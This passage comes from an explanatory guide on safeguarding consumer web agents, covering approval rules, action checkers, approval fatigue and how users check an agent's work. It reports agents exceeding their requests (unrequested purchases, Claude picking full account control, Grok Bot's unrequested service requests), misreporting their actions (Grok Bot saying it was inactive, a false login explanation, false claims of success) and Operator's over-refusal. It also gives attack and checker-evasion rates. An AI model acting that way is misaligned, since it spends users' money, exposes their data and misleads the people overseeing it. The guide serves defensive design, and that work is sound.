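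**Read-only access.** According to Meta, users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any. This prevents an attacker from using it to send phishing emails from the user's address, as Zenity did with Claude's extension. But the agent may still pass on what it reads, as with Shane Mac's bank balances, unless the user also restricts where it can write. For example, it could type the information into a web form.

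**Hidden passwords.** Muse keeps passwords in a separate store and can use them to sign in without showing them to the model. It handles payment cards similarly, using substitute tokens. Dots became able to sign in with saved logins on 2 December 2026. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that with 1Password, OpenAI doesn't show the password to the model.

An agent can't reveal a password it has never seen, so an attacker can't get the password from it to use later or on other sites. But once the user approves a sign-in, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears its cookies. During that time, a deceived dot could misuse the account without knowing the password. Users can reduce this risk by restricting which websites the dot may open and clearing its cookies after a sensitive task.

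Muse also ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected inbox. Many sites let anyone who can read a person's email reset that person's password, so without such a rule, an agent with read-only access to email could help an attacker get into many of the user's other accounts. Zenity got Claude's extension past two-step logins by having it wait for emailed codes.

The rule's reliability depends on how Meta enforces it. If a program removes the codes before the model reads the inbox, a planted message can't make the model reveal them. An attacker may be able to get around the rule if Meta only instructs the model to ignore the codes. Meta doesn't specify which method it uses in its explanation for British users.

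Meta adds a separate security agent, Sentinel, that compares Muse's actions and outgoing information with the permissions the user has granted. This is a useful second check, but a monitoring agent can also make mistakes. Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injections occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before launch.

All these limits also depend on users knowing what they have allowed. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., believed he had denied Muse access to his text messages but found that its Mac app had copied them from his computer. A Meta executive replied that this happens only if the user opts in. In Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, Aten answers that even if he did click something, a system that surprises people like this is badly designed. He is right whichever account is correct, because users can't withdraw access they don't know they gave.

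For a simple task, it is safest to give the agent very little. To book a free table at Rossi's, it needs the restaurant's site and the user's name, phone number and email address, but not the user's inbox or a saved card. An attacker who deceived the agent with a planted review could then obtain those contact details or cause a false booking, but couldn't empty a bank account.

### Whether to block these browsers for now

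In December 2025, the analyst firm Gartner advised organisations to block AI browsers until they could adequately manage the risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists its reasons, which include prompt injection, passwords lost to phishing sites and expensive mistaken purchases. Gartner also worried that employees would have the browser complete their security training, and objected that the default settings put convenience ahead of security. Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes the firm's advice that security chiefs block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future".

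According to AllMind, some security practitioners consider a blanket ban unsustainable and would assess each AI service separately. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic argue for layers of protection, so that an attack has to get past all of them.

How much layered safeguards help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose an agent has three safeguards and each misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same attacks get past all three, one in ten gets through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. Chrome's critic is promising because it doesn't read the text that may have misled the main model, whereas three models reading the same page would be more likely to make the same mistake.

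Developers could settle much of this by publishing attack success rates with each safeguard switched off in turn, then with all of them on. Independent testers should attack the finished product, adapt their attacks to its safeguards and report how many attempts they made. If no attacks succeeded in several such tests, the case for a ban would be considerably weaker. If success rates kept rising steeply with the number of attempts, as they did for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Gartner's advice would look justified for any agent with access to valuable accounts.

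Companies would also need to know how often agents are attacked in ordinary use and how much harm the successful attacks cause. Developers are best placed to collect these figures from their own records. It also matters how quickly developers fix reported flaws, and based on Zenity's evidence, Google has the strongest record of the five.

Until those figures exist, the decision should depend on what the agent can reach. If one page in 100,000 contains an attack and 1.4% of attacks succeed, a company with 1,000 employees using agents as heavily as in the earlier example would suffer two or three successful attacks a year. It could tolerate that if the agents only researched hotels on separate machines, without access to company accounts. If they could reach the payroll system, where one attack might cost $1 million, the company should follow Gartner's advice.

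## Deciding which actions wait for the user's approval

Limiting an agent's access can't remove all the danger, because most useful tasks need some access that can do harm. An agent that books tables has to be able to press "Confirm", and one that answers email has to be able to send it. For each such action, the developer must decide whether the agent acts alone, asks the user first, hands over the browser or refuses. Asking too rarely lets mistakes through, but asking too often can too, because people who see dozens of approval requests a day stop reading them.

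### Sorting the actions

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) separates tasks, which are the user's goals, from actions, which are the steps towards them. OpenAI rated both by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Buying shoes is a task. Searching for shoes and opening the checkout page are harmless actions within it, but paying for them needs a safeguard. A developer can sort an agent's actions in much the same way:

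1. List the actions the agent can take, including those that only some tasks need. For Rossi's, these include opening the site, choosing a date, typing a phone number, confirming and cancelling.
2. Let the agent act alone when the action changes nothing outside its workspace, or nothing that matters. Comparing restaurants and filling a shopping basket usually belong here.
3. For the remaining actions, compare what a request saves with the cost of the interruption, as for the $1 review of each run. Suppose 5% of actions are wrong, the user catches 80% of errors and an interruption costs 25 cents. A request before a booking where an error costs $20 saves 5% × 80% × $20, or 80 cents, so the agent should ask. A request before archiving a newsletter, where an error costs 50 cents to fix, saves only 2 cents.
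4. Have the user take over if the agent shouldn't perform the step even with permission. Typing a password is the usual example, since an approval request would still leave the password with the agent.
5. Refuse if approval wouldn't make the action safe enough. A user can check the date of a booking in a few seconds, but a short request can't show whether buying a particular stock is sensible.
6. Ask about anything the list doesn't cover.

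| Action | Who acts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare restaurants or fill a basket | The agent, alone | The user can ignore or undo the result |
| Confirm a booking, place an order, send a message or delete files | The agent, after asking | Other people act on it, or it is hard to undo |
| Type or change a password | The user, by takeover | An agent that learns the password can leak it |
| Buy shares or move money between bank accounts | Nobody, because the agent refuses | The loss can be very large |

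A change in technology can move an action from one group to another, as it has moved paying from takeover to approval. According to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*, Operator had users enter passwords and payment details themselves. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) explains that Dots can now pay without seeing the card number, once the user approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan.

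Whether an action should wait for approval can also depend on its details. Sending a summary of bank balances to the user's private chat is harmless, but Shane Mac's agent posted one to his company's Slack. If a developer treats "send a chat message" as a single action, the agent will either ask for approval needlessly before sending private notes or fail to ask before disclosing information to colleagues.

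### How often Operator asked

OpenAI's tests of Operator are the first detailed public evidence on whether an agent asks for approval when it should. Before adding safeguards, the company ran the model on 100 prompts resembling expected uses such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which the user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were partly irreversible or potentially severe: an email sent to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. With only 100 prompts, the true rate of these more serious errors could be from about 2% to 11%.

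The medication reminder is probably the most dangerous of the five, although it involves no payment and no message to anyone else. A rule requiring approval only for purchases and emails would not have covered it.

OpenAI then tested a version that was supposed to ask for confirmation before finalising any action that affects the outside world. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, it asked 92% of the times it should have, on average. About one consequential action in 12 would therefore go ahead without confirmation, as happened a few weeks later when Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without asking. The model could also be much less reliable in one category than the average suggests. Scores of 94% in 19 categories and 54% in the last would still average 92%.

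The 92% figure doesn't measure how often the agent asks for approval unnecessarily. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be unusable, so developers should also publish the rate of unnecessary requests.

OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%, but does not explain how it calculated this. The figure makes sense only if users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. If 92% of mistakes trigger a confirmation request, confirmations prevent 92% of mistakes when users catch all of these, but only 37% when users catch 40% of them.

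Operator had two further safeguards against its own mistakes. It refused high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions, 94% of the time on a set of artificial examples. On sites where mistakes could do more harm, such as email services, a watch mode paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI kept confirmations, refusals and watch mode when it moved Operator to a newer model, o3, in May 2025.

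Watch mode has an advantage over confirmations because it doesn't depend on the model recognising a dangerous action. But it can only establish that someone is at the screen, and that person may not be paying attention. It also doesn't suit an agent that works in the background.

Caution also has drawbacks. OpenAI deliberately made Operator quick to refuse, and it accepted only 55% of harmless requests on a standard test, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. Futurism's *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food* recalls complaints that Operator asked users for help too often with tasks it should have managed alone. The article similarly objects that users of Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, can't start a task and walk away, because they have to be present for any important step. This is a fair complaint when the agent takes almost an hour to order cupcakes, as it did for an OpenAI researcher.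 Sending approval requests to the user's phone would remove much of the inconvenience, provided the agent can wait for an answer.

### Fixed rules, the agent's judgment and action checkers

After deciding which actions should wait for the user's approval, a developer still needs a way to recognise them while the agent is working. Fixed rules, the agent's own judgment or a separate action checker can each do this, but they fail in different ways.

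A fixed rule is ordinary program code that stops the agent whenever a condition holds, for example when it tries to open a bank's website. Text planted on a web page can't override it, and a tester can verify it with a few runs. The condition is hard to write because the program has to determine from a button's label whether clicking it commits the user to anything. One restaurant calls its last button "Confirm", another "Complete" and a third "See you soon!" The condition can also be too narrow. For example, a rule tied to card payments doesn't cover store credit.

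The agent's own model can understand "See you soon!" from its context, and Operator relied heavily on this kind of judgment. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes the instructions that Johann Rehberger obtained from the product. Under these instructions, the model was supposed to ask "before the final step of any task with external side effects", including purchases, deletions, appointments and messages. It was not supposed to ask before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. Booking a free table at Rossi's would count as an appointment, so Operator should have asked before pressing "Confirm".

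The model that misunderstands a request also decides whether to ask about it. If it takes "find the cheapest eggs" as permission to buy them, it has no reason to stop for approval. A rule that requires approval before the final step can also fail when an earlier step has consequences. The agent in the Australian gym case removed a stranger from the waiting list while testing what the system allowed, and a model could easily have classed that as an intermediate step.

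An action checker can compare the agent's intended action with what the user authorised. Suppose the user asks only whether Rossi's has a table on Friday, and the agent is about to press "Confirm". The checker needs just the request and the intended action to detect that the user hasn't authorised this step.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives examples from Anthropic's programming agent. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. In another case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The checker stopped both actions. No attacker was involved in either case, but both actions would have exceeded what the user asked for.

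Other actions are harder to judge without context. A checker given only the action "post this summary to Home projects" can't determine whether the group contains the user's family or their employees. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that its checker may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or it lacks information about the environment. Anthropic later improved the checker by giving it more of that information, such as whether a code repository is public. For a web agent, this could include a chat group's members or a shop's refund terms. But extra information can include text written by an attacker, which is why Chrome never shows its checking model the page itself.

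In a sensible design, fixed rules cover the few actions that are both serious and easy to recognise, and a checker examines the rest. The agent should still ask the user when it has to guess, because a checker given only "book a table at 7:00" may not detect that the user wanted 7:30.

### The rules for Muse and dots

According to Meta, Muse shows the user what it is about to do and waits for approval before it sends an email or buys something. Purchases need approval every time. For other tasks, the user can let Muse proceed without asking each time and choose how long that permission lasts. The user can also set how often Muse checks in.

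Sentinel, Meta's security agent, enforces these choices. Meta executive David Singleton says that an action goes ahead if it matches a user permission or a system rule, and that otherwise the user gets an approval request. The request doesn't pass through the model, so a planted message can't make the model suppress it.

A check against permissions can't help if the user has granted more than they realise. Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, asked Muse to sell some items on Facebook Marketplace, and it drafted a message that included his home address for pickup. He expected it to check with him before sending the message, but he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time", so Muse sent his address to everyone who made an offer. Engadget reports that Robb first accused the agent of acting without permission and later explained that he had granted it.

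Meta's fixed rule for purchases would have protected Robb's money but did not protect his address. It is odd that the rule covers purchases, which shops will often refund, but not the disclosure of an address to a stranger, which can't be undone. Muse could also ask for approval before giving a home address to someone new, even if the user has allowed messages in general.

OpenAI's Dots have built-in rules for when to act alone and when to ask, Engadget reports. Users can add Custom Rules that allow an action, require approval for it or block it. If an action could affect accounts or share information, a separate check called auto-review then compares it with the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* adds that users must always do some sensitive jobs themselves, such as changing a password.

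According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, Custom Rules can make a dot more or less cautious, but neither Custom Rules nor the dot can lift the read-only limit on its unprompted research. The article says scheduled tasks follow different rules, so the limit may not apply when a user asks for a check every morning.

Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* shows how specific a user's own rules need to be. Its spending rule covers free trials and subscriptions as well as purchases, and specifies that a budget is a limit, not permission to buy. The article recommends applying the rule to every payment method, because dots can also use payment details saved on shops' websites. Under its email rule, approving one message doesn't authorise later ones.

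These are good rules, but they are written in ordinary language, so a model presumably has to interpret them. For example, it would have to decide whether accepting a "complimentary first month" starts a subscription. A tester could measure how dependable the rules are by repeating OpenAI's Operator test on dots and Muse, with and without user-written rules. The results should include the share of necessary approval requests each agent makes and the number of unnecessary ones.

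### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention to approval requests as they see more of them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The best figures come from programmers using Claude Code, which used to ask before running commands or changing files, so the figures may not apply to people using web agents.

Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of requests in an earlier count by Anthropic and 97% in its August 2026 figures. These rates alone don't prove that users were careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 98% of requests if 98% were harmless. Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

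Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the checker allowed.

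The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue lowered the rate, but it was already low at the start, so asking for approval less often would probably not have been enough to make the testers careful.

Someone booking a restaurant might do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A shell command is also much harder to read than "Pay $31.43". Anthropic wanted to reduce the number of requests and was testing its own product, so an independent replication with web tasks would be valuable.

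Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because people may reject a plan they dislike without having spotted any danger. Still, the rejection rate for plans suggests that users read at least some of them.

A web agent could agree on limits with the user at the start. The user might approve "a table for two at Rossi's on Friday, between 7:00 and 8:00, with free cancellation". The agent could then take a 7:00 table without asking but would have to ask about 8:45. A program can compare the booking details with those limits just before the agent books, so this one approval replaces several later ones without relying on the agent's judgment.

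In August 2026, Anthropic made its checker the default in Claude Code for most subscribers on individual and team plans. On 22 October, it announced that the same approach would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. The published data covers only Claude Code, and Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to business systems.

### When fewer requests are safer

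A checker can let fewer mistakes through while asking the user far less often. Suppose an agent is about to take 100 actions, two of which are harmful. Suppose also that a user who is asked about all 100 gets tired and catches only 40% of the harmful ones. On average, the user stops 0.8 harmful actions and lets 1.2 through.

Now suppose a checker examines the actions first and sends only the suspicious ones to the user. It flags 90% of the 2 harmful actions (1.8) and 20% of the 98 harmless ones (19.6). The user gets about 21 requests instead of 100, pays more attention to each, and catches 80% of the harmful actions among them. That stops 1.44 harmful actions and lets 0.56 through, less than half as many as before.

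The result depends on both the checker and the user:

| Arrangement | Requests | Harmful actions that go through |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything, user catches 40% | 100 | 1.20 |
| Checker flags 90% of harmful actions, user catches 80% of those | 21.4 | 0.56 |
| Same checker, but the user still catches only 40% | 21.4 | 1.28 |
| Checker flags 40% of harmful actions, user catches 80% of those | 20.4 | 1.36 |

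If an attentive user catches 80% of the harmful actions the checker flags, the checker has to flag more than half of all harmful actions to beat asking about everything, since a tired user would catch 40% that way. If the user is no more attentive with 21 requests than with 100, even a checker that flags 90% does slightly worse than asking about everything, because the user catches only 36% (90% × 40%). A developer should therefore measure how many errors users catch under each arrangement before reducing the number of requests.

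The checker's miss rate also varies a great deal with the test. Anthropic's checker missed 11% of the planted commands in the experiment with paid testers. Resilient Cyber cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 17% for real cases in which the agent had gone too far. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the checker with artificial examples, Anthropic improved it, and its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which the checker missed 81% across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. At that rate, it would let through about 1.6 of the two harmful actions in the invented example.

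A fixed rule that the agent always asks before certain kinds of action can limit the damage from a bad checker. Suppose ten of the 100 actions are payments or messages, including one of the harmful ones, and the agent always asks about these. With the checker that flags only 40%, the rule reduces the number of harmful actions that go through from 1.36 to 0.88, and the user gets about eight more requests. With the checker that flags 90%, the rule reduces that number only from 0.56 to 0.48. The rule is most useful when the developer doesn't know how good the checker is.

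Claude Code's checker usually blocks a suspicious action instead of asking the user to approve it. Claude then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Blocking works only if the checker rarely stops harmless actions. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Resilient Cyber cites, it would block fewer than one of the 98 harmless actions in the example. At 20%, it would block about 20 of them, and many errands would stall. A web agent with such a checker should ask the user about suspicious actions and block only those that no errand would require, such as sending a saved password to a stranger.

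### What a request must show

A user can catch a mistake only if it is visible in the approval request. If the agent has selected the wrong day at Rossi's, the user can't tell from "I'm about to complete your booking. Should I proceed?" The user is much more likely to notice the error in "Book Rossi's for two on Saturday 16 January at 7:30 pm, free to cancel until noon that day", especially if the weekday is in large type.

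In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, Operator tells the user that it has selected all the emails under a label and asks for confirmation before deleting them. The user can look at the accompanying screenshot, but the message leaves out two useful details, how many emails there are and whether the user can recover them. Someone expecting to delete 40 notifications would probably stop if the message mentioned 4,000 emails.

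| Action | What the user needs to see |
|---|---|
| Booking | Place, weekday and date, time, number of people, cancellation terms |
| Purchase | Item, quantity, seller, total with shipping and taxes, recurring charges, payment method, refund terms |
| Message | Exact wording, every recipient, attachments, and who can read it if it goes to a group |
| Deletion or cancellation | Number and names of the items, who else is affected, how long the user has to undo it |
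| Lasting permission | Which future actions it covers, who will receive information, when it ends |

Tom's Guide recommends that users ask for several of these details, including recurring charges and the exact recipients. Developers shouldn't leave this to users, because someone who has never had a free trial turn into a subscription may not think to ask.

If the action differs from the user's instruction, the approval request should begin with the difference: "You asked for 7:30. Rossi's has 7:00 or 8:45." The user then doesn't need to remember what they asked for. The narrowest permission should also be the default. Robb would probably have noticed what he was agreeing to if Muse had preselected "allow one time" and described the alternative as "send your home address to everyone who makes an offer".

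The important details in an approval request should come from the checkout page or the payment system, not from the agent's summary. Operator reported the wrong total for the eggs, and the same mistake in a request would have led Fowler to approve the wrong amount. Sending the request directly to the user, as Muse does, doesn't prevent such errors if the model still writes the description. A program should copy the price, recipient and date from the action it is about to carry out.

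An agent that works in the background has to deal with late answers. If it asks at midnight about an $80 train ticket and the user approves at breakfast, the fare may have risen to $95. The agent should check the details again just before buying, and ask again if any have changed. If the user doesn't answer, the agent should not buy the ticket, since the user may be asleep.

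## Showing what the agent did, and whether people catch its mistakes

An approval request shows the user only one action. For the rest of a run, the user depends on what the product displays and has to notice when something in it is wrong. Making the display easier to follow may not help people notice mistakes. In a small experiment by Microsoft researchers, a better-organised display made people more confident in the agent's answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

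### Before, during and after a run

| What the user sees | When | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan the user can edit | Before | A misread request, or a step the user never wanted | Slips in carrying out a correct plan |
| A live view of the browser | During | A wrong click or an odd website, in time for a takeover | Anything that happens while the user looks away |
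| An activity log | During and after | Unrequested steps, and gaps the agent filled with a guess | A small error among dozens of entries, or a step that never reached the log |
| A final report with evidence | After | A result that doesn't match the request | Side effects elsewhere, and errors the agent repeats in its own report |

Mistakes are easiest to correct in the plan, before the agent acts. If a user only asks whether Rossi's has a table and the plan ends with "confirm the reservation", the user can delete that step. But a plan can't show that the agent will later click Saturday instead of Friday, or that the restaurant will have only 7:00 and 8:45 free.

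Personal agents often show less than this. Mint notes that, for convenience, they often don't spell out their steps. In three of the incidents described earlier, the user learned of the agent's mistake from another source: Fowler from his credit card app, Benning from the shop's email and Mac from an employee.

### Microsoft's three studies

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for agents that use a browser. It offers all four displays: a plan users can edit, a browser view they can watch and take over, a text log whose entries link to screenshots, and a closing summary with a final answer. Each of the paper's three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

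In the first study, participants ran the agent on three tasks at the same time, to imitate someone who is busy with other things. One in nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket went wrong, as did five in ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten in twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

Participants could have seen many of these errors by looking in the right place. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none found the correct price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items added to the basket when the basket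 held two, and the participant believed the log.

Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive. Several had doubts about how the agent was working but didn't investigate. One of them saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

Eight participants from the first study returned for the second, which tested three kinds of summary with the long log still available beside them. Participants judged whether the answer from each finished run was correct. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The cited summary was a short text with links to screenshots. The checklist listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and what it had assumed.

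| Display | Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | Correct judgments when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

These differences are suggestive at best, because each display came with its own three tasks and the checklist's may have been easier. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and in outline it frequently was. An agent can go to the right museum's website, open the ticket page and multiply correctly, but still give the wrong total because it guessed one price, and a flowchart of its steps doesn't show that the price was a guess.

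The third study compared the original display with a new one that added the checklist to the full log, linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots, and highlighted the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

| | Original display | New display |
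|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display saved some time, mostly for participants who found an error, who took 230 seconds instead of 271. But it didn't help participants catch any more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. (These counts follow from the averages in the paper.)

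The results for users' confidence are more worrying. With the original display, people felt noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful reason to look again. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements were the cause. They had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's log, so any requirement the log wrongly recorded as met also got a tick.

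Twelve participants are too few to settle any of these questions. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy, time and overall confidence all include no effect. The interval for the rise in confidence when participants missed an error only just excludes no effect, and that comparison rests on 11 judgments with each display. Many participants also redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. All the participants had used agents before and worked in technology, so the general public might well do worse.

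Even so, the catch rate affects whether a review is worth its cost. In an earlier example, a $1 review made a 90% reliable agent profitable only if the reviewer caught more than 60% of its errors. These participants caught 54%, although with so few judgments the true figure could be well above or below 60%. They also spent almost four minutes on each answer, long enough for many people to book the restaurant themselves. That time costs more than $1 for anyone who values it above about $16 an hour.

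### Checks that can't find the error

A larger experiment helps explain why people miss errors even when they try to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's program contained a planted defect but still passed the supplied tests. The instructions warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

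Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed. They did some additional checking in 65 of the 71 cases, so the misses weren't mainly due to laziness. But the checking produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those the participant didn't recognise what the evidence meant.

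One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not have revealed the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Checks on web errands can miss mistakes in the same way. If a user opens the airline's email just to make sure the flight exists, the email would look equally convincing if the agent had booked the wrong day.

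Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that a frequent flyer would catch more of a web agent's booking errors than someone who has used the agent for months but rarely flies, though nobody appears to have tested that.

### Why watching fails

Consumer agents have included live views since Operator, and these let users step in. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people supervise web agents on manipulative pages, such as ones with hidden terms or defaults that favour the seller. Supervision improved the results, largely because participants stopped the task when the agent did something they didn't expect. But the usual layout puts the agent's written plan beside its live browser, and eight participants described switching between the two. They often missed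 actions because the page changed so fast.

A slower agent would give people more time to check its actions, but they would also have to keep watching when nothing is wrong. Suppose a booking takes five minutes and the agent gets 95% of them right. A user who watches every run will sit through an average of 20 runs, or an hour and 40 minutes, for each error, which may be a single click on the wrong date. Most people would stop watching long before then.

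Dissanayake and colleagues trace the concern that people will miss an automated system's mistakes to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which argued that a person who only supervises a machine loses the practice needed to step in when it fails. Later studies found that people monitor a system less when it is usually reliable.

In the coding experiment, participants' attention seems to have faded very quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop replicates, a reminder that the agent makes mistakes may be useful for about one task.

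When an agent works in the background, users don't watch it live. Eight of the 12 participants in Microsoft's first study said they would rather leave the agent running, do something else and review the result later. They then had to reconstruct what had happened, and one complained that after missing the moment it was "hard for me to go back".

For most tasks, software that alerts the user to particular discrepancies is a better substitute for watching the agent. In the coding experiment, participants readily identified a defect when a failed test and a comment pointed it out, which is unsurprising but very different from 39%. A program can check whether the basket contains the right number of items or whether a message is going to someone outside the family. It can't check a preference that the user never expressed, so the display should list the agent's assumptions, with the most consequential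 first.

The user should also be able to find the relevant part of a long log without reading all of it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, suggests organising an agent's actions by goal instead of by time. Under "choose dates", for example, a user would see only the steps that determined the dates. Participants in Microsoft's study wanted to go back to the step that went wrong, change it and continue from there, which would make finding an error much more useful.

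### The agent's account of itself

A user can ask the agent what it did instead of reading a log, but the answer may be wrong. In September 2026, Business Insider reported that one Instinct user's agent told him it had used a saved session to get into an account, when it had actually read a login code from his email.

The difference matters because a saved session is existing access, whereas emailed codes can also be used to get into other accounts. Someone who believed the agent's explanation would have no reason to reconsider its access to their email.

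The best documented case involves Grok Bot, the agent that posted Mac's bank balances. In *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026), the security company NewCore describes what happened when it gave two employees Grok Bot accounts. Every request to the company's email, calendars and other services had to pass through NewCore's gateway, a program that holds each request until the employee approves it. Over five days, the bots made 31 requests that nobody had asked for, and the gateway blocked them all.

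One employee turned down four offers from his bot to set up recurring tasks, and the bot replied that it would stop offering. According to Buzzarena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation*, the gateway recorded 12 requests from the bot the next morning, starting at 7:46. When the employee asked at 5:38 that afternoon what it had been doing, the bot checked its history and answered that it had contacted none of the services and had been inactive overnight.

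SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié* explains that Grok Bot's requests came from background checks that run on the provider's servers and don't appear in the history the model can read. The model searched that incomplete history and accurately reported finding nothing, so it probably wasn't hiding anything. An agent answers questions about its past actions by generating new text from whatever records it can read, so asking it again, or asking it to be honest, wouldn't have helped.

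The headline of Cybernews' *Told four times to stop, Grok tried to open Gmail and Slack* is slightly unfair, because the employee had refused scheduled tasks, and the background checks were a separate feature that couldn't be turned off at the time. Grok Bot's developer has since added an off switch but leaves the checks on by default. The distinction would hardly matter to the employee, because the bot had led him to believe it would do nothing unless he asked.

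NewCore sells the gateway that caught the requests, so it benefits from the story. But it says the developer's support team confirmed that the background checks exist, which makes the central finding credible. Two accounts at one company can't show how often agents misrepresent themselves, though *Babysitting AI Agents* also lists misrepresentation as a kind of failure that users report. In the *StressWeb* tests described earlier, agents often reported success on tasks they had not completed.

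Users and testers can check an agent's account against a record that the agent doesn't write:

| What the agent or its log reported | What had happened | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| It used a saved session | It read a login code from the user's email | The inbox, since a saved session shouldn't need a new code |
| It was inactive overnight | It made 12 requests the next morning | The access log of a gateway or the connected service |
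| It added three items to the basket | The basket held two | The basket |
| The eggs cost $19.68 | The card was charged $31.43 | The card statement |

Few users will do this for every run, and they shouldn't have to. A developer can have a program compare the agent's report with the basket or the payment record before the user sees the report. The activity log should also come from the software that carries out the agent's requests. If the background system and the chat keep separate histories, each will look complete even when it is missing actions recorded in the other.

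### A flight in the wrong month

Suppose that in January 2027 a user asks an agent to book a direct flight from Boston to Chicago on Friday 12 March, returning on Sunday 14 March, for under $250. The airline's calendar opens on January. The agent moves it forward one month instead of two, selects 12 and 14, and buys a non-refundable ticket for February. It then reports:

"Your flights are booked! You're flying direct from Boston to Chicago on Friday the 12th and coming back on Sunday the 14th. The total was $188, well under your limit, and the airline has emailed your confirmation."

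Every statement in this summary is true. February 2027 has 28 days, so 12 February and 12 March are both Fridays, and checking the weekday doesn't help. The plan was also correct, because it specified March. The live view showed the word "February" above the calendar for perhaps a few seconds.

A detailed activity log would be accurate but of little help: "Opened calendar. Clicked next month. Selected 12. Selected 14. Clicked search." A reader could work out the mistake by counting the clicks on "next month", but few people would read such a log unless they already suspected an error.

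The error becomes obvious if the record puts the request next to the booking, with the differences first:

| | The user's words | The airline's booking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound | "Friday 12 March" | Friday 12 February 2027 | **Different** |
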